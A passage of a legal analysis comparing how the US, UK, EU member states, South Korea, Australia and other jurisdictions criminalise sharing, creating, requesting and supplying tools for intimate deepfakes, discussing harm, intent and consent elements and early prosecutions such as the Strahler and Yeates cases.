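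For a victim under 18, the Act replaces the harm element with a purpose element. The prosecutor must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire, but does not have to prove lack of consent. The maximum sentence rises to three years. Oddly, if a teenager posts a fake nude of a classmate and honestly thinks it is funny, her distress does not make him guilty under this provision, although an adult victim's distress would be enough. A jury would seldom believe that he did not mean to humiliate her. The Act also leaves images that amount to child pornography to older laws with much heavier sentences, so this offence mainly covers nude pictures outside those laws.

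Threats are a separate offence, which requires a purpose to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. The prosecutor need not prove that the threat frightened anyone. Because coercion is one of these purposes, the offence covers a man who demands real nude photographs instead of money, a case in which English blackmail law is uncertain. The maximum sentence for threatening to publish a deepfake of an adult is 18 months, compared with two years for a real image.

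Victims do not have to show harm to get an image taken down. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, which need only state a good-faith belief that the person shown did not consent. But victims have no clear route to damages. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, notes that the Act does not expressly let victims sue, and that it is unsettled whether a 2022 law allowing civil claims over real intimate images also covers forgeries.

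### The first federal cases

James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* describes a campaign against at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone. He made pornographic videos that appeared to show a woman with her father and sent them to her co-workers. He demanded nude photographs from his victims' mothers, threatening to circulate explicit images of their daughters if they refused. He also left voicemails threatening rape. He used the faces of local boys to make sexual images, which he posted online.

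He pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking, and producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse. *The Rabbit Hole*, Beck's account drawn from court records, reports that the indictment contained two counts of cyberstalking, for four counts in all.

Only part of this conduct could support the charge under the new Act. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, and *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the Act's criminal provisions took effect as soon as Trump signed it. By then, Strahler's campaign had been going on for five months. According to the television network A&E, prosecutors filed federal charges on 23 June 2025, so the forgery count rests on what he published in the roughly five weeks after the signing.

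A jury would easily have found the harm element proved. Strahler's threats to the mothers show he knew the images would hurt and wanted to exploit that. Beck also reports that while one victim was trying to find out who was sending the messages, Strahler posed as a sympathetic friend and texted her that his heart hurt for her. He therefore knew she was suffering, and he carried on. As for actual harm, she had gone to the police, and sending sexual videos to a woman's co-workers is an obvious way to damage her reputation.

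The Act also requires that a reasonable person be unable to tell the forgery from a real picture, and this element might have been more contentious at a trial. The same victim could tell that the AI images were fake because they looked glossy and the body did not resemble hers. A co-worker who had never seen her undressed would not notice the wrong body, but anyone could see the glossy finish. Strahler pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide whether the images met this requirement.

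In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, as Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The forgery count, which Beck identifies as the one for adult victims, carries at most two years. The other offences must account for at least 13 years, so the sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for only publishing a deepfake.

Prosecutors can often use the federal cyberstalking offence instead, which has a maximum sentence of five years and requires a course of conduct and an intent such as harassing or intimidating the victim. The US Department of Justice's *Commerce Township man pleads guilty* describes Joshua Stilman, who admitted cyberstalking. In early 2025, before the Act existed, he made AI nudes of a woman and threatened to send them to her nearly 100,000 social media followers if she stopped answering him. Prosecutors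 were still using the older offence for this kind of campaign more than a year after the Act came into force. WDEF's *New York man accused of harassing Georgia student with AI-generated nudes* (2026) reported cyberstalking charges over months of alleged harassment. The new Act adds most where there is a single post or the defendant never contacts the victim.

Two arrests in May 2026 fit that description better. The US Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that Cornelius Shannon had published at least 360 albums of deepfakes showing about 90 women since the day the Act became law, which drew millions of views. Arturo Hernandez allegedly published about 113 albums showing about 50 women. Many of the victims are celebrities or politicians. Each man faces up to two years in prison.

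If the allegations are true, these cases will test the harm element in a way that Strahler's did not. A man who posts fake pornography of an actress for strangers may want attention, money or sexual excitement, and may never think about how she will feel. Prosecutors would then need to prove actual harm, either through a woman who knows of the images and is willing to describe their effect on her, or through evidence that the images damaged her career or reputation. They would not need this for all 90 women, since harm to one supports one conviction. Intent looks easier to prove against Hernandez because, according to Beck, his accounts allegedly advertised some of the images as showing women he knew, and one album reportedly used graduation pictures from a high school yearbook.

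The government can also act against a website without convicting anybody. In June 2026 it seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which hosted hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. The US Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* calls this the first domain seizure under the Act. A federal judge had to find only probable cause to believe that the sites were being used to break the law, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a conviction. Visitors could browse the sites by tags such as "degradation" and "slave", which suggests an intent to humiliate. French police arrested a man in Nice, but on French charges. Four months later the American authorities seized two more domains, which sold hacked intimate images of women and girls. The US Department of Justice's announcement,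 *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026), did not mention the Act.

### Four European approaches

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since that October, covers more kinds of material than the American Act but has a stricter harm requirement. It added article 612-quater to the Criminal Code, which sets a prison term of one to five years for causing someone "unjust damage" by spreading, without their consent, images, video or voices falsified or altered with AI. The material must be capable of deceiving people about whether it is genuine. It does not have to be sexual, so the article could cover the fake recording of the Maryland principal, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not. The article does not cover forgeries made with an ordinary photo editor that has no AI in it.

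The Italian offence requires damage, and intent to harm cannot substitute for it. If the victim suffers no damage, a prosecutor can charge at most an attempt. Italian law also presumes that serious crimes require intent, so the offender must have wanted the damage or knowingly accepted the risk of it. In most cases, the state can prosecute only if the victim files a complaint.

The same law created a general aggravating factor, which can raise the sentence for other crimes by up to a third. It applies only if the AI served as an insidious means of committing the crime, made it harder for the victim or the authorities to guard against it, or made its consequences worse. A fraudster who clones a relative's voice would probably qualify, while one who uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in a begging letter probably would not. The factor does not apply on top of article 612-quater, because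 AI is already an element of that offence. Italy also set a specific penalty of two to six years for using AI to deceive people in the exercise of their political rights.

Directive 2024/1385, the European Union's law on violence against women, requires that harm be likely, not that it occur. Under Article 5, member states must criminalise producing or altering material so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activity, and then making it accessible to the public without consent, where this is "likely to cause serious harm" to that person. They must also criminalise threatening to do this in order to coerce someone. A directive binds only governments, so nobody can be convicted under Article 5 itself. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to put it into national law, and they may go further, for example by dropping the harm condition.

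Article 5's provision on real images covers intimate parts as well as sexual activity, but its provision on manipulated material refers to sexual activity and does not mention nudity. A deepfake of a woman standing naked may therefore fall outside the minimum that states must enact. Italy may have more to do before the deadline, because its new article requires actual damage, whereas the directive requires states to punish publication that was likely to cause serious harm.

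Ireland's main offence is in the *Harassment, Harmful Communications and Related Offences Act 2020*, which predates generative AI and does not mention it, but defines an intimate image to include a picture of what "purports to be" a person's private parts. Section 2 makes it an offence to distribute, publish or threaten to publish such an image without consent, if the person intends to cause harm or is reckless about causing it. The maximum sentence is seven years. Section 3 covers a person who did not intend harm or consciously risk it, but only if the publication seriously interfered with the victim's peace and privacy or caused alarm, distress or harm. Its maximum is 12 months. The Irish legislature thus used both of the American options, but in separate offences with very different maximum sentences.

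England's false communications offence, in section 179 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, covers any knowingly false message meant to cause non-trivial harm to its likely audience, including people who could foreseeably see it after others forward it. Senders with a reasonable excuse are not liable, recognised news publishers are exempt, and the maximum sentence is six months. In an early conviction that did not involve AI, a court jailed Dimitrie Stoica for three months. During riots in several English cities in August 2024, he had pretended in a TikTok livestream that a far-right mob was chasing him through Derby. Posting a deepfake of a riot with the same intention would be the same offence.

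### One video under five laws

Suppose a man uses AI to make a realistic video of a colleague having sex and posts it on a public pornography site under her name, without labelling it as AI-generated. He wants other users to admire his work and hopes that she never finds it. For two months nobody who knows her sees the video. Then a co-worker recognises her and tells her, and she is too distressed to come to work. In the last column, the man instead posts the video in the office group chat to humiliate her.

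| Law | Public site, before she knows | Public site, after she finds out | Office chat, to humiliate her |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Probably not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Italy, article 612-quater | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty, if she complains | Guilty if it damages her and she complains |
| Directive 2024/1385, once in national law | Guilty if serious harm was likely | Guilty if serious harm was likely | Depends on whether the chat is "the public" |
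| Ireland, section 2 | Guilty if he knew of the risk | Guilty if he knew of the risk | Guilty |
| England, section 179 | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty if the video passes as real |

Under the American and Italian laws, the offence is complete only when a co-worker happens to visit the website two months later, although the man has done nothing new. Under the Irish law, the result depends on what he was thinking when he posted the video. His hope that she would never find it is evidence against him, because it suggests that he knew it would hurt her. Under the directive, a court would look at how likely harm was when he posted the video. Harm is likely if he used a public site and a real name, and less likely if he used a small private forum and a false name.

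The English offence does not apply to the public post, because the man did not intend to harm anyone. Other English offences cover him without proof of a harmful purpose. He did intend harm in the office chat, but he could argue that the video conveyed no false information if every colleague could see that it was fake.

### What a harm element achieves and what it leaves out

A harm element narrows an offence less when the other elements exclude most harmless conduct. The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies only to realistic sexual images, published without consent, that are not of public concern. Publications that meet all those conditions are rarely harmless, unless the victim never hears about them or does not mind. Italy's Article 612-quater, by contrast, covers any deceptive AI image or voice. Without its damage requirement, someone who circulated a convincing fake clip of a friend singing would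 face at least a year in prison. Harm elements are therefore more useful in general deepfake laws than in laws limited to sexual images.

Fair warning is also a good argument for requiring intent, since most people know that they should not set out to hurt others. It does not support requiring actual harm, because someone who posts a deepfake as a joke cannot know in advance whether the subject will suffer, and therefore whether he is committing a crime. A requirement of likely serious harm gives him some warning, because he can at least ask himself how an ordinary person would react.

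In the United States, the strongest reason for a harm element is constitutional. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and the justices in the majority contrasted it with laws on fraud and defamation, which punish lies that do specific harm. A deepfake is a kind of falsehood, so a deepfake law that requires harm is easier to defend under *Alvarez*. A harm element may not be necessary, however. In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images even though the ban did not require a malicious motive. But that court relied on the privacy of real images, and a deepfake reveals nothing private about the person's body, so Congress had some reason to be cautious about omitting a harm element.

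Requiring proof of intent or harm mainly disadvantages victims whose abusers want something other than their distress, such as sexual gratification. The American offence covers that purpose when the victim is a minor, but when she is an adult the prosecutor has to prove actual harm instead, which may mean telling her about the images. If investigators find a site with thousands of victims, most of whom don't know they are on it, prosecutors must decide whom to tell. They can partly avoid this problem by proving reputational harm, because a woman's colleagues can think less of her without her knowing why, but they still need evidence that somebody recognised her.

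None of the five laws covers a man who makes a deepfake and keeps it to himself, and the harm element is only part of the reason. Each law requires him to at least share, send or threaten to publish something, so Congress could remove the harm element from its Act and still not cover him. A legislature can punish creation and keep a purpose element, as New Hampshire does in its deepfake felony, but that would still not cover a man who makes the video for his own pleasure.

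## Writing an offence that bans making or sharing an intimate deepfake outright

The law in England and Wales took almost eleven years to move from requiring malice to covering someone who makes a fake nude and never shares it. In 2015 Parliament banned sharing real sexual images in order to cause distress. In 2024 it removed the need to prove that purpose and extended the ban to deepfakes, and in 2026 it also banned creating or requesting them.

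### From distress to consent

Section 33 of the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*, often called the revenge porn law, created an offence with a maximum sentence of two years. It covered disclosing a private sexual photograph or film without the consent of the person shown and "with the intention of causing that individual distress". A court could not infer that intention merely because distress was a natural and probable consequence of the disclosure. A man who sent his ex-girlfriend's picture to his football team could therefore say that he was showing off, and the prosecutor needed other evidence, such as an angry message, to prove that he intended to distress her.

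The purpose element excluded people with other motives and also weakened cases against people who had the required motive. The Law Commission's 2022 report, *Intimate Image Abuse*, found that a prosecution could fail even when the offender admitted sharing the picture without consent. The Commission recommended a "base" offence of taking or sharing an intimate image without consent, whatever the reason. More than 300 respondents to its consultation supported the idea, although people who answer consultations are not a representative sample of the public.

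The Commission also rejected any requirement to prove harm. Victims react differently, and a trial that examined how badly a victim had suffered would be hard on her and could cause the prosecution to fail. The Commission preferred to leave harm to sentencing, when the victim can describe it in a statement.

The Commission still recommended more serious offences for people who act to humiliate, alarm or distress the victim, or to obtain sexual gratification. It reasoned that these people are more blameworthy, though it accepted that their victims do not necessarily suffer more. It compared this distinction to the one between murder and manslaughter.

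The government accepted the recommendations in November 2022, according to the Law Commission's *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*, and Parliament replaced section 33 with section 66B of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* from 31 January 2024. Under section 66B(1), a person commits the base offence by intentionally sharing a photograph or film which "shows, or appears to show" someone in an intimate state, without that person's consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. The words "appears to show" extend the offence to deepfakes. The maximum sentence is six months, compared with two years for the offences in sections 66B(2) and 66B(3), which apply only if the person shared the image to cause distress or obtain sexual gratification.

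Suppose a man posts a deepfake of a colleague in the office chat and says it was a joke. A prosecutor can charge him with sharing it to humiliate her. If the jury is not sure he meant to humiliate her, section 66B(12) allows it to convict him of the base offence instead, which has a maximum sentence 18 months shorter. Under the American *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a prosecutor who can prove neither intent nor harm loses the case.

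Magistrates' courts try the base offence, and they normally cannot hear a case unless prosecutors bring the charge within six months of the offence. A woman who discovers a year later that someone shared a deepfake of her may be too late, unless prosecutors can prove one of the purposes and charge a more serious offence. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the limit to up to three years, provided that prosecutors bring the charge within six months of having enough evidence, but this change was not in force when the Act passed.

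The same Act extends the consent-based approach with two offences that the Commission had advised against. One covers secretly copying an intimate picture that someone sent to be viewed for a limited time, and the other covers sharing an image of a person with semen on it. Neither requires a harmful purpose.

### What consent means

Under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, a person consents if they agree by choice and have the freedom and capacity to make that choice. Consent can be general, so a performer can license a studio to make any sexual images of her without approving each one. However, as under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a person who agrees to an image being made has not thereby agreed to it being shared.

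The prosecutor must prove that the person shown did not consent, and the simplest way is to ask that person. In practice, police will therefore still have to tell many victims about images they have never heard of, but a consent-based offence does not require victims to prove that the news hurt them.

The reasonable-belief test protects a man who asked his colleague, heard her say yes and had no reason to think she was joking. Sincerity alone does not protect a man who assumed she would not mind because she posts bikini pictures, since he could easily have messaged her to ask.

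The offence of sharing an image to cause distress has no reasonable-belief test, so a mistaken belief in consent is not a defence, though few people who set out to humiliate a woman will have believed she consented.

### The dispute over private creation

The Law Commission did not want to criminalise making a deepfake. It accepted that the practice might be common and could cause harms similar to other intimate image abuse, but most of the harm it heard about arose when someone shared the image or threatened to. It also did not want to criminalise possession, noting that people forget where they have stored files and that police could not act on every report.

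Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, and the Conservative peer Charlotte Owen led the argument for going further. In April 2024 the Conservative government proposed a creation offence that depended on the maker's purpose, but its bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election. That September, Owen introduced a private member's bill that would have made it an offence to create such an image without consent, whatever the maker's purpose, or to ask someone else to make one. *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (McGlynn and Toparlak, 2024) sets out much of the reasoning.

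Opponents of a creation offence argue that a man who makes an intimate deepfake for himself has done little more than imagine a colleague naked, which nobody wants the state to punish. The philosopher Carl Öhman used the term "the pervert's dilemma" for the fact that people condemn private deepfakes but tolerate private fantasies, even though the woman may never learn of either. McGlynn and Toparlak reply that a deepfake is a file that its maker can share, deliberately or by accident, and a hacker can steal.

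That reply is correct, but it shows only that the image is risky, which is a weak argument for convicting a man who deletes the picture after five minutes. McGlynn and Toparlak avoid this weakness by arguing that making the image itself violates the woman's sexual autonomy and dignity, because someone else has decided how she appears and what she does in it.

It is hard to say where the autonomy argument should stop. A pornographic story about a real colleague, or a pencil drawing of her, also uses her sexually without her agreement, yet few people would criminalise either if its author kept it private. Section 66E covers only images that look like photographs or films. The risk of a leak explains that limit better than autonomy does, since a realistic image can do far more damage if it gets out. The case for the offence is strongest when it uses both arguments, with autonomy explaining why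 making the image wrongs the person depicted and risk explaining why the law should punish only realistic fakes.

McGlynn and Toparlak also call deepfake creation "the new voyeurism". The law punishes a man who secretly films a woman undressing even if he never shows anyone the film, so they would treat a man who fakes such a film the same way. This is a good answer to the claim that the law should not regulate private sexual conduct. But a voyeur learns something true about the woman's body, while a deepfake maker does not. English voyeurism law also required a purpose of sexual gratification when they wrote, so the comparison supported punishing private creation but not an offence that ignored motive.

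Some of their evidence is more about circulation or fear than creation. They quote a victim who said that looking at the original photograph now "feels like the picture of an assault", but she could say this only because she had found out about the deepfake. They also cite a 2024 survey in which 91 per cent of women who responded thought that deepfaking threatened women's safety. The survey is a reason to take that fear seriously, but it does not show whether banning private creation would reduce it.

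An outright ban also has a benefit that does not depend on catching offenders. If creating intimate deepfakes is a crime, websites and apps that exist to create them have no lawful use. McGlynn and Toparlak expect this to put pressure on the payment companies that handle these services' money and the search engines that send them visitors.

#### Young offenders and the proof of motive

Another worry is that a ban without a purpose element will criminalise teenagers who think they are joking. This worry is reasonable, since about four in five of the people South Korean police caught for deepfake sex crimes in 2024 were teenagers.

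In England, though, section 66E changes less for them than it seems to. It applies only to images that appear to show an adult. The *Protection of Children Act 1978* already makes it an offence to make an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child, with a maximum sentence of ten years and no purpose element. A boy of 15 who makes a fake nude of a classmate was therefore committing a much more serious crime long before 2026. The new offence adds pictures of his teachers and of pupils who are 18. In either case, his protection is the discretion of police and prosecutors, who can deal with children outside court. This is weaker than a limit in the statute because it depends on who handles the case.

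Supporters of a consent-based offence say that motive is too hard to prove. The Law Commission made this point about sharing, and it is stronger for creation, where there may be no caption, recipient or threat to show what the maker wanted. Defenders of a purpose requirement can answer that the images themselves are evidence of motive. A jury that sees 200 fake nudes of one woman on a man's laptop will not struggle to infer that the purpose was sexual gratification. If the offence also covers gratification for somebody else, as section 66B(3) does, it includes a man who makes the images for paying customers.

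The answer works for the typical case, so dropping the purpose element probably adds fewer convictions than campaigners suggest. But the purpose element leaves out deepfakes made as jokes, for bets, to test a new app or to impress friends, and it gives every other defendant an incentive to claim one of those motives. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on whether making a deepfake as a joke should be a crime. If it wrongs the woman as much as making the same picture for pleasure, the purpose element doesn't protect anyone who deserves it.

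### Creating and requesting

Ministers accepted that consent should decide the matter. *Deepfakes and the criminal law*, in Solicitors Journal, explains that they first planned to put the creation and request offences in the Crime and Policing Bill but moved them to a data bill already before the House of Lords. That bill received final approval on 19 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. The offences came into force the following February, a few weeks after an outcry over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok.

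Section 66E of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* uses the Act's definition of an intimate state, which covers a person in underwear or on the toilet as well as nudity and sex. A picture edited to show a colleague in a bikini instead of a suit is harder to classify, because the definition leaves out most things "of a kind ordinarily seen in public".

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also excludes some edits to real intimate pictures. A man who brightens or crops an intimate photograph that his girlfriend gave him does not create a new one, but he does if he edits out her underwear or pastes in another person.

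Under section 66F, posting in a forum to ask whether anybody can "do" a picture of a colleague counts as a request, and so does accepting someone's offer to make one. The recipient of the request can live anywhere, so the offence covers requests to makers abroad. Asking for a particular detail in an image is also an offence. The statute refers to consent to the request rather than to the image, so a woman who agreed that her partner could commission a picture from one artist has not agreed to his advertising for one on a public website.

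Both offences carry up to six months in prison. Prosecutors have up to three years to bring a charge, which allows for images that come to light late, but they must do so within six months of having enough evidence. After a conviction, a court can treat the picture and any device containing it as things used to commit the crime, and take them from the offender.

The offences have gaps. Section 66E does not cover a man who receives a deepfake from a friend and keeps it. English attempt law does not apply to minor offences of this kind, so someone whose image tool blocks his prompt has probably committed no crime. Section 66F is unlikely to cover him either, because it applies to requests made to people, and typing into software is hard to describe as asking a person.

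There is also no creation offence equivalent to the two-year offences for sharing. A man who makes a deepfake as part of a plan to humiliate his colleague faces the same maximum as one who was trying out an app, until he sends it or threatens to. That is odd, because the Commission kept motive in the law mainly to separate people who differ in blame. A judge can still consider motive when sentencing within the six-month maximum.

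The statute gives no examples of a reasonable excuse. The Commission had suggested that sharing could be excused for evidence in a court case, medical treatment or a news story of real public interest. It is hard to think of many reasons for making a realistic fake nude of someone without asking them. A researcher testing detection software might have one, although volunteers or invented faces would usually be enough. Parliament seems to have had doubts about the defence too, since the Act requires the government to review it and publish a report by early February 2028.

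### How other legislatures have drafted the ban

South Korea made a similar change faster and ended with a much broader law. Its 2020 deepfake offence applied only to people who made images in order to distribute them. In September 2024, after reporters exposed Telegram groups that traded fake pornography of students, teachers and soldiers, the National Assembly removed that requirement and raised the maximum sentence to seven years. It also criminalised possessing, buying, storing or viewing such material. Legislators removed the word "knowingly" from a draft of the possession clause because they feared that offenders would plead ignorance, though Korean criminal law still generally requires intent.

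The Korean viewing offence covers people whom the Law Commission thought the criminal law should not cover. Its logic is clear, since viewers provide the demand for the images. But a person can open a link without knowing what it leads to. Viewers also usually cannot check whether the woman in a video agreed to it, whereas a maker can always ask for consent.

Dutch law covers the private making of intimate deepfakes, though the Netherlands did so without passing a deepfake law. Its criminal code punishes anyone who intentionally and unlawfully makes "an image of a sexual nature" of a person. Legislators wrote that wording with hidden cameras in mind, but in November 2023 an Amsterdam court applied it to a man who had made a deepfake video of the television presenter Welmoed Sijtsma. The offence is per se for making an image but partly harm-based for publishing one. If someone publishes an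 image that was lawful to make, such as a picture a girlfriend posed for, the prosecutor must prove that the publisher knew publication could disadvantage the person shown.

Constitutional limits shaped the Australian offence. The federal parliament has no general power over crime but can legislate about telecommunications, so its 2024 law punishes using a phone or internet service to transmit sexual material of an adult without that adult's consent. The sender must know that the person shown does not consent, or be reckless about whether they do. If the sender also made or altered the material, the maximum sentence rises from six years to seven. Making a deepfake offline and keeping it there is a matter for state law. Victoria has punished production since 2023, but only if it is "contrary to community standards of acceptable conduct", which courts must decide case by case. New South Wales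 and South Australia have since added their own offences.

Texas punishes anyone who knowingly produces or distributes a sexual deepfake without the effective consent of the person shown. Florida used to punish only people who "willfully and maliciously" promoted an altered sexual image, but since October 2025 it has also punished people who generate one without consent. The newer offence does not require malice, so a Florida prosecutor has less to prove against someone who makes a deepfake than against someone who spreads it.

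Canada is further behind. Its federal offence covers publishing an intimate image while knowing that the person shown did not consent, or being reckless about whether they did. But it defines the image as a recording of a person, which fits real pictures and not synthetic ones. The government introduced Bill C-16 in December 2025 to extend the offence to realistic deepfakes. British Columbia already lets victims of altered images sue.

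Scotland and Northern Ireland have no equivalent of section 66E, a consent-based creation offence, though both governments are considering one, according to SWGfL, a British online safety charity. Northern Ireland's 2025 consultation proposed keeping a requirement to prove a purpose, such as causing distress or obtaining sexual gratification. An offence with that requirement would probably cover the man with the laptop, whose purpose is easy to guess, but not the one who made the picture for a bet.

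| Law | Acts covered | Fault required | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, section 33 (repealed) | Sharing real images | Intent to cause distress | 2 years |
| England and Wales, section 66B(1) | Sharing | Intentional sharing, no reasonable belief in consent | 6 months |
| England and Wales, sections 66B(2) and (3) | Sharing | As above, with a purpose of distress or gratification; belief in consent matters only for gratification | 2 years |
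| England and Wales, sections 66E and 66F | Creating, requesting | Intentional act, no reasonable belief in consent | 6 months |
| South Korea | Creating, distributing | Intent, against the person's will | 7 years |
| South Korea | Possessing, buying, storing, viewing | Intent | 3 years |
| Netherlands | Making | Intentional and unlawful making | 1 year |
| Netherlands | Publishing | Knowledge that it may harm the person, or knowledge or reason to suspect unlawful making | 2 years |
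| Australia, federal | Transmitting | Knowledge or recklessness about lack of consent | 6 years, or 7 if the sender made it |
| Victoria | Producing | Intentional production, contrary to community standards | 3 years |
| New South Wales | Creating | Knowledge or recklessness about lack of consent | 3 years |
| Texas | Producing, distributing | Knowing act without effective consent | 1 year for a basic offence |
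| Florida | Generating | Wilful act without consent | 5 years |
| Florida | Promoting | Wilful and malicious act without consent | 5 years |
| Canada, federal | Publishing real images | Knowledge or recklessness about lack of consent | 5 years |

Penalties for making an intimate deepfake vary far more between countries than what prosecutors must prove. England and South Korea require roughly the same proof, but a man who makes one deepfake of a colleague for himself faces up to six months in prison in England and seven years in South Korea. England made the offence easier to prove but limited the sentence in return. South Korea also made it easier to prove but kept the heavy sentence, which leaves judges to distinguish a stalker from a schoolboy with very little help from the statute.

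Denmark's government proposed a civil route in June 2025, when it announced that it would use copyright law to give everyone a right over realistic digital imitations of their own face, body and voice. A person could demand the removal of an imitation and claim compensation without proving malice. The government published a consultation draft of the law that summer, with a planned start date of 31 March 2026. The draft applied to making imitations available to the public, so it would not have covered a private deepfake, and it had exceptions for parody and satire. Unlike the criminal laws, it also covered imitations that were not sexual.

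This kind of right suits a victim who mainly wants the picture gone. But she has to pay for a lawyer and find the person responsible, which she may be unable to do if he posted it anonymously.

### The Yeates case

William Yeates, a law student from Adelaide, was the first person prosecuted under Australia's federal deepfake law. Between October 2024 and February 2025, when he was 18, he used photographs from a teenager's social media accounts to make pornographic images and videos of her. Tech Times UK's *Man Who Used AI to Turn Teen Girl's Graduation Photo Into Pornography* (2026) reports that her real school graduation picture appeared on a pornography website beside altered videos that carried her full name and her school's name.

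He pleaded guilty to five charges: two under the new law, two for harassing or offensive use of a communications service, and one for publishing personal data. At a hearing in September 2026 the prosecutor asked for "some actual custody", according to The Queenslander's *‘I will heal’* (2026). On 27 October Judge Anne Barnett sentenced him to two years and three months but released him at once on a three-year good behaviour bond of $500. The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’* (2026) adds that she ordered him to pay the victim's medical expenses and give up his phone and laptop.

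The prosecutor did not have to prove harm to secure a conviction under the deepfake law. The Law Commission thought harm should be considered at sentencing, and the victim described hers before the judge passed sentence. She said she felt sick whenever she saw her graduation photograph, and the judge noted that she needed continuing psychological support.

Motive is less clear. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026) attributes a finding of "no malicious motive" to the judge. Such a finding could not have affected the defendant's guilt, because the deepfake offence has no purpose element. It could have reduced his sentence, but there is little evidence that it did. The Queenslander lists the reasons for leniency as his mental health diagnoses, youth, guilty plea, remorse, treatment, clean record and prospects of rehabilitation.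 Tech Times UK also quotes the judge as saying that the offending involved using online platforms "to humiliate, degrade and harass the victim", which is hard to reconcile with the headline.

The case would probably also have succeeded under an offence that required a harmful purpose, because of the insulting captions he wrote. But the judge found that he was obsessed with the victim and had come to believe, irrationally, that they were in a relationship. A defence lawyer could have used that to suggest that he wanted to be close to her rather than to distress her.

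The same delusion could matter under a consent-based law, depending on how the legislature words the fault element. Under the Australian offence, a man is reckless about consent only if he is aware of a substantial risk that the woman does not agree. A man who sincerely but unreasonably believed that a woman he imagined to be his girlfriend was happy with the pictures might therefore be not guilty. He would be guilty under section 66E, which requires the belief to be reasonable. No report suggests that Yeates claimed to have had consent, and because he pleaded guilty, no court had to decide the point.

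## Banning the tools as well as the acts

Police have to enforce a ban on creating intimate deepfakes against one user at a time, while a single website can serve millions. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that nudification websites get more than 40 million unique visitors a month. No police force could deal with that many people, so legislators have turned to those who build and supply the tools. The ministers' *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) explains that Britain's new tool offence would target the designers and suppliers who profit from nudification, not their customers.

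Another reason was a gap in the law on child abuse images. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* notes that it was already a crime to make or possess AI-generated images of this kind, but not to own or sell a model trained to produce them. Offenders were selling these models, and one anonymous web page linked to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

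A tool offence takes the per se approach further than a creation offence does. The creation offence in section 66E requires an image of a real person who did not consent to it, whereas a tool offence can be complete before anyone has used the tool to make an image or cause harm. English law already treats some hacking tools this way.

### Section 66I of the Sexual Offences Act 2003

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added the section 66I offence, which came into force on 29 June 2026. It covers making or adapting a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", and providing or offering to provide one to someone else. A "thing" includes programs, data files and services. A generator is anything for creating such images or for "facilitating" their creation, so a component may count as well as a finished app.

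The maximum sentence is three years, and offenders sentenced to a year or more in prison also go on the sex offenders' register. The offence also covers acts by British nationals and British companies abroad.

Because the basic offence does not mention consent, it covers generators even if people use them only for consensual images, as Hanson and Levitt confirm. Consent matters only to the defence, which requires the defendant to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the generator to create images without consent. A studio that builds software for making performers' authorised digital doubles therefore commits the basic offence. It escapes conviction if it can show, for example, that the software accepts a person's face only after that person has proved their identity and signed a release.

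The same defence would probably protect a developer who builds a generator and keeps it securely offline, since that is a good way to prevent misuse. Duff and Marshall's argument about careful gun owners left this case open. The defence would not protect the developer if they then used the generator on a colleague's photograph.

Section 66I does not punish using or possessing a generator, but it can still apply to an individual at home. Suppose a man trains a LoRA, a small add-on file that adjusts an existing image model, so that the model can produce nudes of his colleague. Mai and colleagues note that this takes only a few pictures and an ordinary computer. He has adapted a thing for use as a generator, and he faces up to three years in prison before he has made any pictures. If he had instead made a nude image by uploading her photograph to a nudification website, he would face at most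 six months. A reusable file that he could pass to others may deserve a higher maximum, but the gap is hard to justify if he never shares it.

Defendants also have separate defences if they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or as part of their work for the intelligence agencies or Ofcom, the communications regulator. Anyone can use the crime-prevention defence, so a university team building a detector might try it.

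#### The reasonable-person test

Under section 66I, the prosecutor must prove that a reasonable person, "having regard to all the circumstances", would consider that the defendant made or supplied the thing for use as a generator. Mai and colleagues describe the English generator offences as defining a generator by the intent behind it, which is wrong for section 66I because its test is objective. A developer who sincerely thinks of an app as an art project is still guilty if a reasonable person would conclude from its name, advertising and functions that it was made for use as a generator.

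Evidence of intent can still help the prosecutor, since "all the circumstances" presumably include a message in which the developer tells a friend what the app is really for. But the prosecutor can win without such evidence, which matters when the developer is a company with no single state of mind to prove.

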